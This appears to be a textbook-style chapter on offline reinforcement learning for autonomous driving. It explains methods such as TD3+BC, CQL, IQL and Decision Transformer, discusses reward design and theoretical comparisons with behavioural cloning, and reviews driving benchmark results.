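Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that a much simpler restriction worked about as well as the leading methods of the time. They started from TD3, a standard online algorithm, and added a behavioural cloning term to the policy's objective. The result, TD3+BC, gives the policy's action $\hat a$ in each logged state the score

$$\lambda\,Q(s,\hat a) - (\hat a - a)^2$$

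where $a$ is the recorded action, and trains the policy to make the average score as high as possible. The first term rewards actions with a high Q-value, the second penalises distance from the recorded action, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

Suppose the recorded action is an acceleration of −1 m/s², and the Q-value rises by $g$ for each additional m/s². The best compromise is $-1 + \lambda g/2$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $g = 0.4$, the policy brakes slightly less, at −0.8 m/s². If the critic overrates acceleration so badly that $g$ is 4, the policy accelerates at 1 m/s² towards the slower car. The cloning term limits the damage from a wrong critic more when $\lambda$ is smaller.

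The squared penalty also pulls the policy towards the average of different drivers' actions, as in plain cloning. BCQ can avoid this because its generative model produces those actions as separate candidates.

TD3+BC has become a standard baseline, according to *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which builds a stronger method by adding later design choices to it. But Fujimoto and Gu found a problem in every offline method they tested, including their own TD3+BC. A finished policy could do well on average and still do very badly in some episodes, and for a car the worst episodes matter more than the average. Performance also depended on exactly when training stopped. Policies trained online with TD3 were much steadier. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that the offline policies generalise poorly to states missing from the data because they never act during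 training.

In traffic, whether an action is safe depends on what other drivers do at the same time. Suppose the logs contain many merges into small gaps, and in nearly all of them the car behind slowed down to make room. In one recording, the car behind keeps its speed and the driver waits. Merging is a common action in this state, so BCQ and TD3+BC do little to prevent it, even though the data contain few merges in front of a car that does not slow down.

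Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Beyond Policy Support*, measure this mismatch as

$$\Delta_I = \log\frac{p(\text{others' recorded motion} \mid s, \text{recorded path})}{p(\text{others' recorded motion} \mid s, \text{new path})}$$

If the car behind keeps its speed in 80 per cent of cases where the driver waits but in 5 per cent of cases where the driver merges, $\Delta_I$ is $\log 16$, or about 2.8. Such probabilities are hard to estimate directly for whole traffic scenes, so Selim and colleagues train two classifiers to tell recorded paths from the policy's own. One takes only the scene and the path as input, while the other also takes the movement of the surrounding traffic. The difference between their scores estimates $\Delta_I$, and training penalises the policy when this estimate is too large.

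On difficult nuPlan scenarios with reactive traffic, the penalty raised the average score from 70.1 to 72.9 out of 100. When traffic replayed the log, it made no real difference (78.8 without it and 78.3 with it). The method also penalizes merges that the other driver would have made room for, because the recording shows only what that driver did when nobody merged.

### Lowering the values of untried actions

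Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves the policy free to choose any action and changes the critic instead. In the most common version, Kumar and colleagues train the critic to minimise

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(Q(s,a)-\text{backup target}\right)^2\right]$$

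$\mathcal{D}$ is the log, and $\hat\pi_\beta$ is the frequencies of the actions in it. The second part is the ordinary Bellman error. The first part is a penalty with weight $\alpha$. The logarithm of a sum in the penalty is a smooth version of the maximum, so it is large when any action has a high value. The penalty subtracts the average value of the logged actions, so high values add little to it when they belong to those actions.

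For each action, the gradient of the penalty is the action's softmax share minus its logged frequency. The softmax share is $e^{Q(s,a)}$ divided by the sum of that quantity over all actions. The table shows one step for the earlier example, with $\alpha$ and the step size both set to 1 and the Bellman error left out.

| | Brake | Hold speed | Swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current value | 2 | 1 | 5 |
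| Logged frequency | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Softmax share | 0.047 | 0.017 | 0.936 |
| Gradient of the penalty | −0.65 | −0.28 | +0.94 |
| Value after one step | 2.65 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Gradient descent moves each value against its gradient, so the value of swerving falls and the values of the two logged actions rise. Swerving still has the highest value after one step, but two more steps bring it down to 2.81, below braking at 3.44. Its value falls more slowly as its softmax share shrinks. In full training, the Bellman error also moves the values of braking and holding speed towards their targets, but not the value of swerving, because the log contains no example of swerving in this state.

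The penalty, which is the logarithm of the sum of $e^{Q}$ over actions minus the value of the logged action, equals the negative logarithm of that action's softmax probability. This is the usual cloning loss for a policy that chooses actions in proportion to $e^{Q}$. CQL therefore trains the critic partly to predict what drivers did and partly to predict what followed. A very large $\alpha$ gives a result close to behavioural cloning, while overestimation returns if $\alpha$ is very small.

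Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$, the critic does not overestimate the policy's average value over the states in the log, though it can still overestimate the value of individual actions. The proof covers simple kinds of critic and some neural networks, but they leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work. On the three Hopper datasets, where the lowest estimate from 20 critics was too high by thousands, CQL's estimates were too low by 7 to 43.

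This kind of pessimism depends on how often drivers took an action, not on how dangerous the action is. Suppose emergency braking is the right choice in some state and has a softmax share of 0.6, but only 1 per cent of logged drivers braked that hard. The penalty's gradient is 0.6 − 0.01 = +0.59, so it lowers the action's value almost as much as if no driver had taken it. The few logged examples raise the value again through the Bellman error, but they may be too rare to restore it fully.

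### Learning only from logged actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), the method of Kostrikov and colleagues, avoids asking the critic about untried actions at all. It trains a second function, $V(s)$, to estimate how good a state is if the policy takes one of the better actions in the log. The two functions minimise

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\left|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)\right|\,u^2\,\right], \quad u = Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

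$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ equals 1 when $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 0.5$, $V$ is the average value of the logged actions. With $\tau = 0.9$, an error counts nine times as much when $V$ is below the value of a logged action as when $V$ is above it, so $V$ moves towards the value of the best one. This lopsided average is called an *expectile*.

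In the example, braking has a value of 2 and a frequency of 0.7, and holding speed has a value of 1 and a frequency of 0.3. The average value is 1.7, and the expectile at $\tau = 0.9$ is about 1.95, close to the value of the best logged action. The false value of 5 for swerving affects neither number, because no driver swerved.

IQL then trains a policy by behavioural cloning, but weights each logged action by $e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$, where $\beta$ controls how selective the policy is. With $\beta = 3$, braking receives a weight of about 1.15 and holding speed about 0.06. The policy then brakes about 98 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent in the log.

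Using two functions also separates good decisions from lucky outcomes. Suppose a driver pulls out without looking and a gap happens to open. If the expectile covered outcomes as well as actions, it would give this lucky case a high value. IQL first averages over the outcomes that followed each action in $Q$, then uses the expectile in $V$ to favour the better actions.

Kostrikov and colleagues compared several methods on simulated robots. In one group of tasks, the robots walk or run, and the data contain many nearly perfect attempts. In the other, a four-legged robot has to cross a maze. The data for the larger mazes contain few or no complete routes, so the learner has to stitch together parts of different routes. A score of 100 on a single task corresponds to expert performance.

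| | Nine walking and running tasks, total | Six mazes, total |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 466.7 | 100.2 |
| Cloning the best 10 per cent of the data | 666.2 | 134.2 |
| TD3+BC | 677.4 | 163.8 |
| CQL | 698.5 | 303.6 |
| IQL | 692.4 | 378.0 |

On the walking and running tasks, discarding the worst 90 per cent of the data achieved most of what the more complicated methods did. Repeated backups helped a lot only in the mazes. Driving logs contain many complete and competent drives, so the maze results probably exaggerate how much stitching can help with driving.

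The measured advantage over cloning also depends on the quality of the cloning baseline. Kumar and colleagues reported that CQL beat cloning by a total of 144.6 to 115.1 on three datasets in which people operated a robot arm in a kitchen. Kostrikov and colleagues list the same scores for CQL, but their own cloned policies reached 154.5, only slightly below IQL's 159.8.

### Conditioning on a high return

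Some methods don't use a critic. *Decision Transformer*, by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), treats a recorded drive as a sequence, much as a language model treats a sentence. Before each state and action, the sequence lists the *return-to-go*, the sum of the rewards still to come. These sums are known in a log because the drive is already over. The model learns to predict each action from the return-to-go, the state and the recent past.

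To use the model, an engineer specifies a high return, and the model produces the actions that went with such returns in the data. After each step, the program lowers the target return by the reward just received. The method never takes a maximum over untried actions, so the overestimation described above cannot occur.

Chen and colleagues reported that Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on the nine walking and running tasks, compared with 63.9 for CQL. Kostrikov and colleagues later pointed out that the CQL scores came from an older version of the tasks, on which scores are generally lower. On the version used for Decision Transformer, CQL averages 77.6. In the mazes, Decision Transformer's total was 112.2, hardly better than cloning, as the stitching example would suggest. Both recorded drives in that example had a total return of 1, so the training data contain no return of 5, and Decision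 Transformer has no backup step that could show that 5 is possible.

Uncertain traffic causes a more dangerous problem, because a high return can be the result of luck. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor et al., 2022) illustrates this with a simple driving task in which one car follows another along a straight road. Half of the time, the leading car brakes hard at the last possible moment to stop just before the 70-metre mark. Otherwise, it speeds up and keeps going.

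For illustration, suppose a driver who follows closely earns 5 if the leading car speeds up and −10 for the crash if it brakes. A driver who leaves room earns 1 either way. Following closely is worth −2.5 on average, so leaving room is clearly better. A return-conditioned model, however, learns

$$\pi(a \mid s, R) \propto \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\;P(R \mid s, a)$$

where $R$ is the requested return. If the engineer requests 5, every matching example shows a driver who followed closely and was lucky. The model therefore follows closely and crashes half of the time. IQL would average the 5 and the −10 and prefer to leave room.

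More data would not help, as *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) shows with a gambling example in which return-conditioned models fail even with infinite data. The paper also shows that these models can reliably achieve only goals that do not depend on chance. In the driving example, requesting a return of 1 would produce safe behaviour. But the engineer would have to know in advance what return a good driver can achieve whatever the other car does, and in real traffic that return changes from moment to moment.

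Villaflor and colleagues' solution, the SPLT Transformer, uses separate models for the car's behaviour and the world's response. According to the survey *On Transforming Reinforcement Learning by Transformer* (2022), the first model proposes a range of behaviours, the second generates a range of plausible responses to each, and the planner looks for a behaviour that works under all of them. In the example, following closely has a worst outcome of −10 and leaving room has a worst outcome of 1, so the planner leaves room. The survey reports that SPLT outperformed earlier methods on several driving tasks in CARLA. However, planning for the worst case can make a car too cautious in dense traffic, and the planner can prepare only for responses its world model has learned to generate.

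*Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2023) keeps the return-conditioned approach but changes the return. Its method, UNREST, estimates how unpredictable the situation is at each moment. For example, the estimate rises as the car approaches a traffic light that may change or enters a lane where another driver's intentions are unclear. UNREST divides recorded drives into segments by this estimate and replaces the return for the whole drive with a truncated one, which depends less on chance. It also estimates uncertainty while driving so it can plan more cautiously.

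UNREST performed better than earlier methods in CARLA, but it requires extra models and settings. It mainly measures uncertainty about what other road users or signals might do, so it will not necessarily detect when a policy is uncertain because it has too little data about a place.

### Where the rewards come from

All these methods need rewards, which engineers have to calculate from the recording. Selim and colleagues' formula for the nuPlan logs shows how many decisions this involves. For each tenth of a second, the reward is

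$$r = \text{progress} \times (\text{six quality factors}) - \text{penalties}$$

Progress is the distance covered along the route, relative to the speed limit. The factors depend on whether the car stays on the road, keeps to the centre of its lane, travels in the right direction, respects the speed limit, keeps a safe time to collision and drives comfortably. Each factor is above 0 and at most 1, so bad driving reduces the reward for progress but never removes it entirely. The penalties apply when the car is close to leaving the road or hitting something.

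The time-to-collision factor reduces the reward when the time to collision is below 3 seconds, and the separate penalty starts below 0.95 seconds. For a car closing on another at 5 m/s, these limits correspond to gaps of 15 and 4.75 metres. The designer has to choose the limits, since nothing in the log shows which are better. With a first limit of 2 seconds, the factor would start reducing the reward at 10 metres instead of 15.

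Selim and colleagues' critic evaluates 3.2 seconds of driving at a time. If the car collides or leaves the road by more than half a metre in that time, the whole period earns −5 and the critic adds no future value. Losing the future value matters more than the −5. If perfect progress earns 1 per step, then with their discount of 0.99 perfect driving is worth $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ in the long run, so a crash can lose the policy up to 100 in future reward on top of the −5.

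### The missing crashes

Careful drivers almost never crash, so almost nothing in a human log receives the −5. Levine and colleagues note that offline learning cannot discover good outcomes that are missing from the data, and they assume that the data contain them. Driving logs easily meet this assumption, but they contain too few crashes for the critic to learn from experience which actions cause one.

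Pessimism partly makes up for this. If the gap has shrunk to 8 metres and every recorded driver brakes, CQL lowers the value of holding speed because no driver did it. The policy correctly brakes, but it does so because holding speed was unusual, not because the critic has learned that a crash would follow. The same penalty would lower the value of a harmless action that drivers happened not to choose, such as moving slightly to one side for a better view.

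The substitute is weakest in an emergency. If the policy has let the gap shrink to 3 metres at a closing speed of 5 m/s, the log may contain no similar state. Braking, swerving and doing nothing are then all untried, so their rarity can't be used to tell which is best.

Dense penalties, such as one based on time to collision, provide some of the missing information. A reward that penalises only crashes gives the same score to a driver who brakes early and one who brakes at the last moment, as long as neither hits anything. A time-to-collision penalty gives the late braker a lower score. The log contains many more moments of moderate danger than crashes, and backups can pass the penalty for each one to the decisions that led to it, so the critic can learn to favour decisions that avoid danger.

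Offline reinforcement learning still cannot learn how the danger would have ended. The penalty applies to states that drivers reached, and in nearly all of them the driver responded sensibly. The log does not show what happens if a car holds its speed with half a second left before a collision.

Time to collision is also an imperfect measure of danger, because it assumes that both cars will keep their present speeds. Two cars travelling 3 metres apart at 30 m/s have a closing speed of zero, so their time to collision is infinite, even though the second driver could not react in time if the first one braked. A penalty on the gap itself would catch this case but miss others, such as a child hidden behind a parked van, and neither measure changes when the road is wet.

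Another approach makes more use of the dangerous moments in the log. *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) compares ways of identifying critical moments from the data alone, so that a CQL policy can learn more from them. This helps if near misses are present but rare, though it does not create examples of crashes.

Selim and colleagues add artificial examples, much as the ChauffeurNet researchers did for imitation. They displace the car from its recorded position and construct a path that rejoins the recorded one two seconds later. This produced 12,108 recovery examples, or 1.6 per cent of their data. Surrounding traffic still moves as it did in the recording, so the examples show how to return to the original path but not how other drivers would have reacted.

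Examples of crashes have to come from a source other than careful driving. Noguchi and Yamamoto collected theirs by running imperfect policies in a simulator. Their critic can learn directly from these examples that certain actions lead to a collision, but what it learns depends on how realistically the simulated vehicles behave just before a crash. They also keep the new policy close to paths derived from expert driving.

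## When should it beat imitation, according to theory?

Offline reinforcement learning uses rewards that cloning ignores, but its value estimates can be wrong. In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) found that no method can reliably beat cloning on perfect demonstrations, but that offline reinforcement learning can do better when the data are slightly imperfect or cover more situations. Their proofs assume conditions that driving only partly meets. Two of the researchers, Kumar and Levine, had also helped develop CQL.

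### How well a log covers good driving

The comparison depends on a coverage coefficient, $C^*$, taken from Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. Let $d^*(s,a)$ be the share of its time that the best possible policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps counting for less because of the discount. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of the log that shows the same state and action. $C^*$ is the smallest number for which

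$$\frac{d^*(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C^* \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

If the best policy spends 2 per cent of its time easing off behind slower cars, but only 1 per cent of the log shows this, $C^*$ is at least 2. It equals 1 only if the log exactly matches the best policy's driving. If drivers visit the right states but choose a wrong action 1 per cent of the time in each, $C^*$ is 1/0.99, or about 1.01. If the log omits something the best policy does, $C^*$ is infinite.

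The best policy here is the one that earns the most reward, so $C^*$ depends on the reward as well as the log. If the designer values progress more than the drivers did, some of the drivers' cautious choices count as mistakes under the reward, which raises $C^*$.

$N$ is the number of recorded steps, $|S|$ is the number of distinct states, and $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead rewards still carry much weight. A discount of 0.99 gives $H = 100$, or ten seconds at ten decisions a second. Guillen-Perez's discount of 0.95 gives two seconds. Kumar and colleagues also assume that each drive's total discounted reward is at most 1, so a designer who gives up to 1 per step would have to divide the rewards by $H$.

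### Two guarantees

The cloned policy in the analysis copies the drivers' action frequencies in every recorded state and acts at random in all others. Leaving out logarithmic factors, Kumar and colleagues prove that its expected loss compared with the best policy is at most about

$$\frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|S|H}{N}$$

The first term is the performance lost by copying the drivers' mistakes, which more data of the same kind cannot reduce. The second is the performance lost by reaching states that are not in the log.

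Their offline learner uses Bellman backups but subtracts a penalty from the value of each action. The penalty shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of times the log shows that action in that state. A manoeuvre recorded 10,000 times therefore gets about a hundredth of the penalty of one recorded once. This is a simplified model of pessimistic methods such as CQL, and its loss is at most about

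$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|S|H}{N}$$

Both terms shrink as the log grows, even when drivers make mistakes, because the rewards help the learner to recognise them.

Suppose there are 100 states, the horizon is 100 steps and the log holds a million steps. The bounds are then:

| | $C^* = 1$ | $C^* = 1.002$ | $C^* = 1.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Pessimistic offline learning | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

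The offline reinforcement learning and cloning bounds are equal when drivers choose a wrong action about once in 500 steps. With four million steps and $C^* = 1.01$, the offline bound falls to about 0.05, while the cloning bound stays at about 0.50.

### What the comparison can show

These figures are upper limits on the loss, so a method with a higher limit may still drive better. They also leave out factors that matter at this scale. In the proof for cloning, the second term has a factor of $\log N$, which is about 14 here. If $|S|H/N$ had the same factor in both bounds, the figures at $C^* = 1.01$ would be 0.64 and 0.51, a much smaller difference.

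The large first term for cloning also assumes that the policy makes mistakes as often as the drivers did. A policy that always chooses the most common action would not copy a mistake that drivers make 1 per cent of the time. Waymo's planner is closer to this kind of policy because it rarely follows an unusual path.

Choosing the most common action fails where most drivers make the same mistake. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove this for a simpler problem in which decisions don't affect later ones. They show that such a policy can keep a loss of at least $C^*-1$ however much data it has. In their example, the mistakes are concentrated in a few states, where they outnumber the correct actions. A driving equivalent might be a busy motorway where most people follow too closely. In the same problem, a pessimistic learner's loss falls towards zero as data grows, so the methods themselves perform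 differently here, not just their theoretical bounds.

The gap at $C^* = 1$ also doesn't prove that offline learning is worse on perfect data. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that a pessimistic learner's loss can shrink in proportion to $1/N$ on nearly perfect data, as cloning's does. But for longer tasks their bound contains $H^4$, which makes it useless in the example above. They believe changes to the algorithm, including a more precise penalty, would remove part of this factor.

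*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) notes that worst-case bounds hold even for pathological problems but cannot show which tasks or behaviour policies are easier. Real driving may be far easier than the example that sets the bound.

These proofs also assume discrete states and actions, whereas those in driving are continuous. Zhang and colleagues think the more favourable results for discrete actions are ill-suited to continuous control, because they require the learner to match the expert more closely than is feasible. Simchowitz and colleagues leave open how much imperfect data offline reinforcement learning would need in continuous systems.

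### Why perfect demonstrations favour cloning

For $C^* = 1$, Kumar and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Whatever the learning method, there is some task with a perfect, consistent expert on which its expected loss is at least of the order of

$$\frac{|S|H}{N}$$

Cloning achieves this up to logarithmic factors, so no other method can be guaranteed to do substantially better without further assumptions. The proof adapts an example from *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020).

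The loss comes from states missing from the log. If the expert spends a share $p$ of its time in a state, the probability that the state is missing from $N$ independent records is $(1-p)^N$, so the expected share of time spent in it while it is missing is $p(1-p)^N$. This is largest, at about $0.37/N$, when $p$ is about $1/N$. With 100 such states and a million records, the policy would be in an unrecorded state on about 0.004 per cent of its steps, so about 0.4 per cent of hundred-step drives would include one. If a wrong action there loses the whole reward, the expected loss is about 0.004, the same order of magnitude as the 0.01 in the table.

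Rewards do not help in these states, because the log has no outcome for a backup to use. Both methods can only guess.

This argument treats every state as unrelated to the others. A neural network that has learned to brake at 29 and 31 metres behind a slower car will probably also brake at 30 metres. Its actual loss therefore depends on how well it generalises, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the main bottleneck for current offline methods.

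Whether the factor $H$ makes cloning worse on longer drives depends on how one counts the data. If each of $n$ demonstrations lasts about $H$ steps, then $N = nH$ and the loss is of order $|S|/n$, which does not depend on $H$. The later analysis by Foster and colleagues generalizes this result. Under the conditions described earlier, and with a fixed limit on total reward, the loss depends on the number of demonstrations and not on their length. A long horizon alone therefore does not justify choosing offline reinforcement learning.

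When the expert's choices vary, Foster and colleagues' bound on imitation's error shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, unless the different choices are about equally good. In driving logs, some differences between drivers affect how good the driving is, but others, such as stopping half a metre earlier, hardly matter.

### Few critical moments

Offline reinforcement learning can have an advantage over imitation when most decisions have several good options. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a robot moving through a tunnel. In the wide parts, it can head in many directions and still reach the goal, but at a narrow opening only one direction works. They call a state *non-critical* if many actions are within a small margin $\varepsilon/H$ of the best value and all the others are clearly worse. Rewards help the learner find one of the good actions quickly, whereas cloning only copies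 what the expert did.

Their theorem assumes that every policy spends at most $1/H$ of its time in critical states, which is 1 per cent in the example. Under this condition, an offline method that stays close to recorded behaviour has a worst-case loss no greater than the lower bound for cloning.

The theorem also assumes that the log contains every action in every state at least a minimum number of times. Its full version adds that $C^*$ must be at most $1 + 1/N$, which allows only about one action in the whole log that the best policy would not take. It is hard to see how a log could meet both conditions, since the first requires such actions to appear repeatedly. The theorem is better read as an explanation of how rewards might help than as a description of a real dataset.

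Driving on an open road partly fits the explanation, because going slightly faster or slower usually makes little difference and the car has time to correct a small steering error. But turns and lane changes make up about 8 per cent of NVIDIA's recordings, well above the 1 per cent limit, although not every moment of a turn is critical.

Offline reinforcement learning should have less of an advantage at merges and junctions, where the right moment to go may be brief and a driver who pulls out in front of a lorry may be unable to undo the decision. Kumar and colleagues find that cloning and offline reinforcement learning perform equally well in critical states, so the theoretical advantage comes from the easier parts of a drive. Even there, the learner would need examples of bad actions, such as drifting towards the verge, and careful drivers rarely provide them.

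### Different starting states

The policy may also start from a different mix of states than the drivers did. Kumar and colleagues mention that this can happen in self-driving. Suppose 1 per cent of a log shows a car waiting at a difficult junction, but the new policy spends 2 per cent of its time there. Then $C^*$ is at least 2, even if every driver acted perfectly.

At $C^* = 2$, the cloning bound in the numerical example is about 50 and the offline bound is 0.16, although no policy can lose more than 1. But the formula exaggerates the problem for cloning, because its first term is meant to account for the drivers' mistakes. If they made none, a policy that copied them correctly would also act well at the junction, however often it went there. The log would still contain too little data from the junction.

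A change of starting state can matter when a human hands over control with the car in an awkward position, or when a company moves its cars from motorways to city streets that are already in the log. Offline reinforcement learning may then help by using rewards to choose among the actions recorded in those states. The states in a new town, however, may be missing from the log. If so, no finite $C^*$ exists, and neither bound gives any guarantee.

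### Imperfect data that cover more

The most useful imperfect data show what happens after a mistake. Kumar, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) explain in *Should I use offline RL or imitation learning?* that failed attempts can teach an offline learner what not to do. Suppose one recorded car closes to 8 metres from the car ahead and brakes in time, while another keeps its speed and crashes. A critic can learn from both drives, whereas cloning would imitate the crash along with the braking. Cloning only the successful drives would discard the evidence of what caused the crash.

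Discarding bad drives can still help cloning by lowering $C^*$, but it leaves less data. In the numerical example, keeping only the best tenth of the log raises the second term of the cloning bound from 0.01 to 0.1.

Kumar and colleagues describe the extra coverage with a threshold $b$. Any state and action that the best policy uses at least a share $b/H$ of the time must make up at least a share $b$ of the data. For example, if the best policy brakes hard for a pedestrian in one step in 100,000, with $H = 100$ and $b = 0.001$, this braking must make up at least one step in 1,000 of the data, a hundred times its frequency under the best policy.

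Under this condition, and with $b$ set to about $\sqrt{H}/N$, the offline bound grows with $\sqrt{H}$, while the bound for cloning the same amount of expert data grows with $H$. However, at a horizon of 100, $\sqrt{H}$ is 10, far above the maximum possible loss of 1, whereas the cloning bound for perfect data in the earlier example was 0.01. The result describes how the offline bound grows as the task gets longer, but it doesn't guarantee that offline learning on noisy data will lose less than cloning expert data.

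The imperfections in ordinary driving logs are less useful. Human drivers vary and make small mistakes, so $C^*$ is probably above 1, but they rarely crash or get into enough danger to need to recover. Kumar and colleagues point out that developers can add such cases by moving the recorded car and simulating what follows, or by keeping data from a cloned policy's test drives. ChauffeurNet used altered paths for imitation, and Noguchi and Yamamoto collected simulated crashes for offline reinforcement learning. The added examples can bring the data closer to meeting the coverage condition, but they are only as realistic as the simulation.

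### What the experiments found

Kumar and colleagues first tested the theory in three small grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping into lava. One world required a precise move at a single gap in a wall, another required precise moves at three gaps, and in the third any wrong step could be fatal. One move in ten went in an unintended direction. Cloning did best when the demonstrations were perfect and began from the right starting states. Offline reinforcement learning did much better when the starting states differed. In the world with three gaps, its advantage also grew as the researchers added more random behaviour to the data.

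They then compared cloning with CQL on expert data from harder simulated tasks. A four-legged robot had to cross a maze, a robot arm had to take an object out of a drawer, and a robot hand had to handle tools and other objects. The table shows the percentage success rates, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Cloning | Untuned CQL | Tuned CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 53.2 | 20.8 | 55.9 |
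| Large maze | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Medium maze, varied starts in the data | 55.2 | 19.0 | 67.0 |
| Large maze, varied starts in the data | 1.3 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| Arm: move an obstacle, open drawer, grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 |
| Arm: close one drawer, open another, grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 |
| Arm: open drawer, grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 |
| Hand: hammer a nail | 71.0 | 62.5 | 78.1 |
| Hand: open a door | 86.3 | 70.3 | 79.1 |
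| Hand: twirl a pen | 73.0 | 64.0 | 74.1 |
| Hand: move a ball | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Untuned CQL did worse than cloning on nine of the eleven tasks and better on one. Tuned CQL did better on eight, though cloning still did better in the large maze and at opening a door. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Tuned CQL's clearest gains are on the three robot-arm tasks. Cloning has a small but clear lead in the large maze with expert data.

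Tuning was therefore as important as the choice between the two methods. Kumar and colleagues tuned CQL without running the policy, by watching the critic's values during training. If the values kept falling, they treated this as overfitting and randomly switched off parts of the critic's network during training. If the values levelled off, they treated this as underfitting and used a different adjustment. For cloning, they reported the best policy from any point in training, which favoured cloning.

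Changing the data made a larger difference than tuning. On the three robot-arm tasks, the researchers trained CQL on attempts by a deliberately noisy program, many of which failed, and trained a cloning policy on an equal amount of successful expert data. CQL succeeded in 85.7, 90.3 and 92.4 per cent of trials, compared with 14.5, 17.4 and 33.2 per cent for cloning. This supports the idea that failures are informative. But the cloned policies usually failed even with 5,000 successful demonstrations per task, so a stronger imitation method might have reduced the gap.

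Results were more mixed across seven Atari games. In five of them, including the racing game Enduro, CQL trained on an even mix of expert and early exploration data scored higher than a policy cloned from the same amount of pure expert data, while cloning won in Pong and Q*bert. In five of the seven games, CQL also beat a method that takes only one step of improvement over the recorded behaviour. This suggests that repeated backups often help when the data contain many different attempts.

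None of these tests involved driving on roads. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends cloning as the first baseline in any offline study. It suggests that if a more complicated method cannot beat cloning, the data may contain too little information for improvement, or the critic may have overfitted. For a driving log, the first problem would require different data and the second better tuning, but a poor score alone would not show which problem had occurred.

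## How large is the advantage in driving experiments?

In driving experiments, offline reinforcement learning has done anywhere from much better to much worse than imitation. A study on Waymo's logs reports three times as many successful drives as with imitation. A study on nuPlan finds an average gain of 0.3 points out of 100 for a plain offline method and 2.2 points for a more specialised one. On nuScenes, a standard offline method did far worse than imitation. These studies differ in many ways, but much of the spread seems to come from how good the imitation policy was and what the training data contained.

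### A threefold gain on Waymo's logs

Guillen-Perez trained three cloned policies and one CQL policy on Waymo's recordings and tested all four in closed loop on 1,000 scenarios held back from training. The best cloned policy and the CQL policy had the same transformer network and training data, so they differed mainly in learning method. The table shows the percentage of test runs with each outcome.

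| Policy | Success | Collision | Left the road | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, simple network | 5.2 | 45.8 | 32.1 | 8.9 |
| Cloning, separate encoders for cars, lanes and so on | 11.5 | 39.2 | 15.6 | 14.1 |
| Cloning, transformer | 17.3 | 31.1 | 0.7 | 18.9 |
| CQL, transformer | 54.4 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 53.2 |

CQL succeeded 3.1 times as often as the best cloned policy, and its collision rate was 7.6 times lower. With 1,000 test scenarios, gaps this large can't be due to chance in which scenarios were selected, but part of them might be due to chance variation between training runs, which the table doesn't report.

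The outcomes are harder to interpret because CQL's success rate, 54.4 per cent, is slightly higher than the 53.2 per cent of drives in which it reached the goal. The cloned policies' results do not have this discrepancy. Either some of CQL's drives counted as successes without reaching the goal, or one of the figures is wrong.

At least 41.5 per cent of the CQL runs failed without colliding or leaving the road. Those cars may have stopped, driven too slowly or strayed from the route. A car that hardly moves has few chances to hit anything, so overly cautious driving may partly explain CQL's low collision rate. It can't be the whole explanation, because at least 50.9 per cent of the best cloned policy's runs also failed without colliding or leaving the road, and that policy still collided far more often.

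Even in the test scenarios, both policies received the ten points from the human driver's future path, which a real car would not have. That path already leads around parked cars and through the correct lane, so a policy can avoid many obstacles by following it. The points may have helped CQL more, because its reward penalised distance from the path, which encouraged its critic to assign higher values to returning to it. The cloned policy had few recorded examples of a car that had strayed and come back. CQL's advantage might therefore be larger or smaller for a planner given only the road to take.

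### How strong was the cloned policy?

A collision rate of 31 per cent is high for cloning on this dataset. The researchers who built the Waymax simulator, which Guillen-Perez also used, trained cloned policies on the same Waymo recordings and tested them in Waymax. They trained each policy three times, and the table shows the average and the variation between runs. The policies controlled acceleration and steering, and the other cars braked to avoid collisions.

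| Policy | Collision (%) | Left the road (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, continuous actions | 11.20 ± 5.34 | 13.59 ± 12.71 |
| Cloning, discrete actions | 4.59 ± 0.06 | 1.11 ± 0.20 |
| Reinforcement learning in log playback | 4.91 ± 0.70 | 4.31 ± 1.09 |

With discrete actions, the policy chooses from a fixed list of accelerations and steering values and gives each a probability. The Waymax researchers suggest that this may make it easier to represent several reactions to the same situation. This change alone cut collisions by more than half and removed nearly all of the variation between runs. The resulting collision rate of 4.59 per cent is close to the 4.1 per cent that Guillen-Perez reports for CQL.

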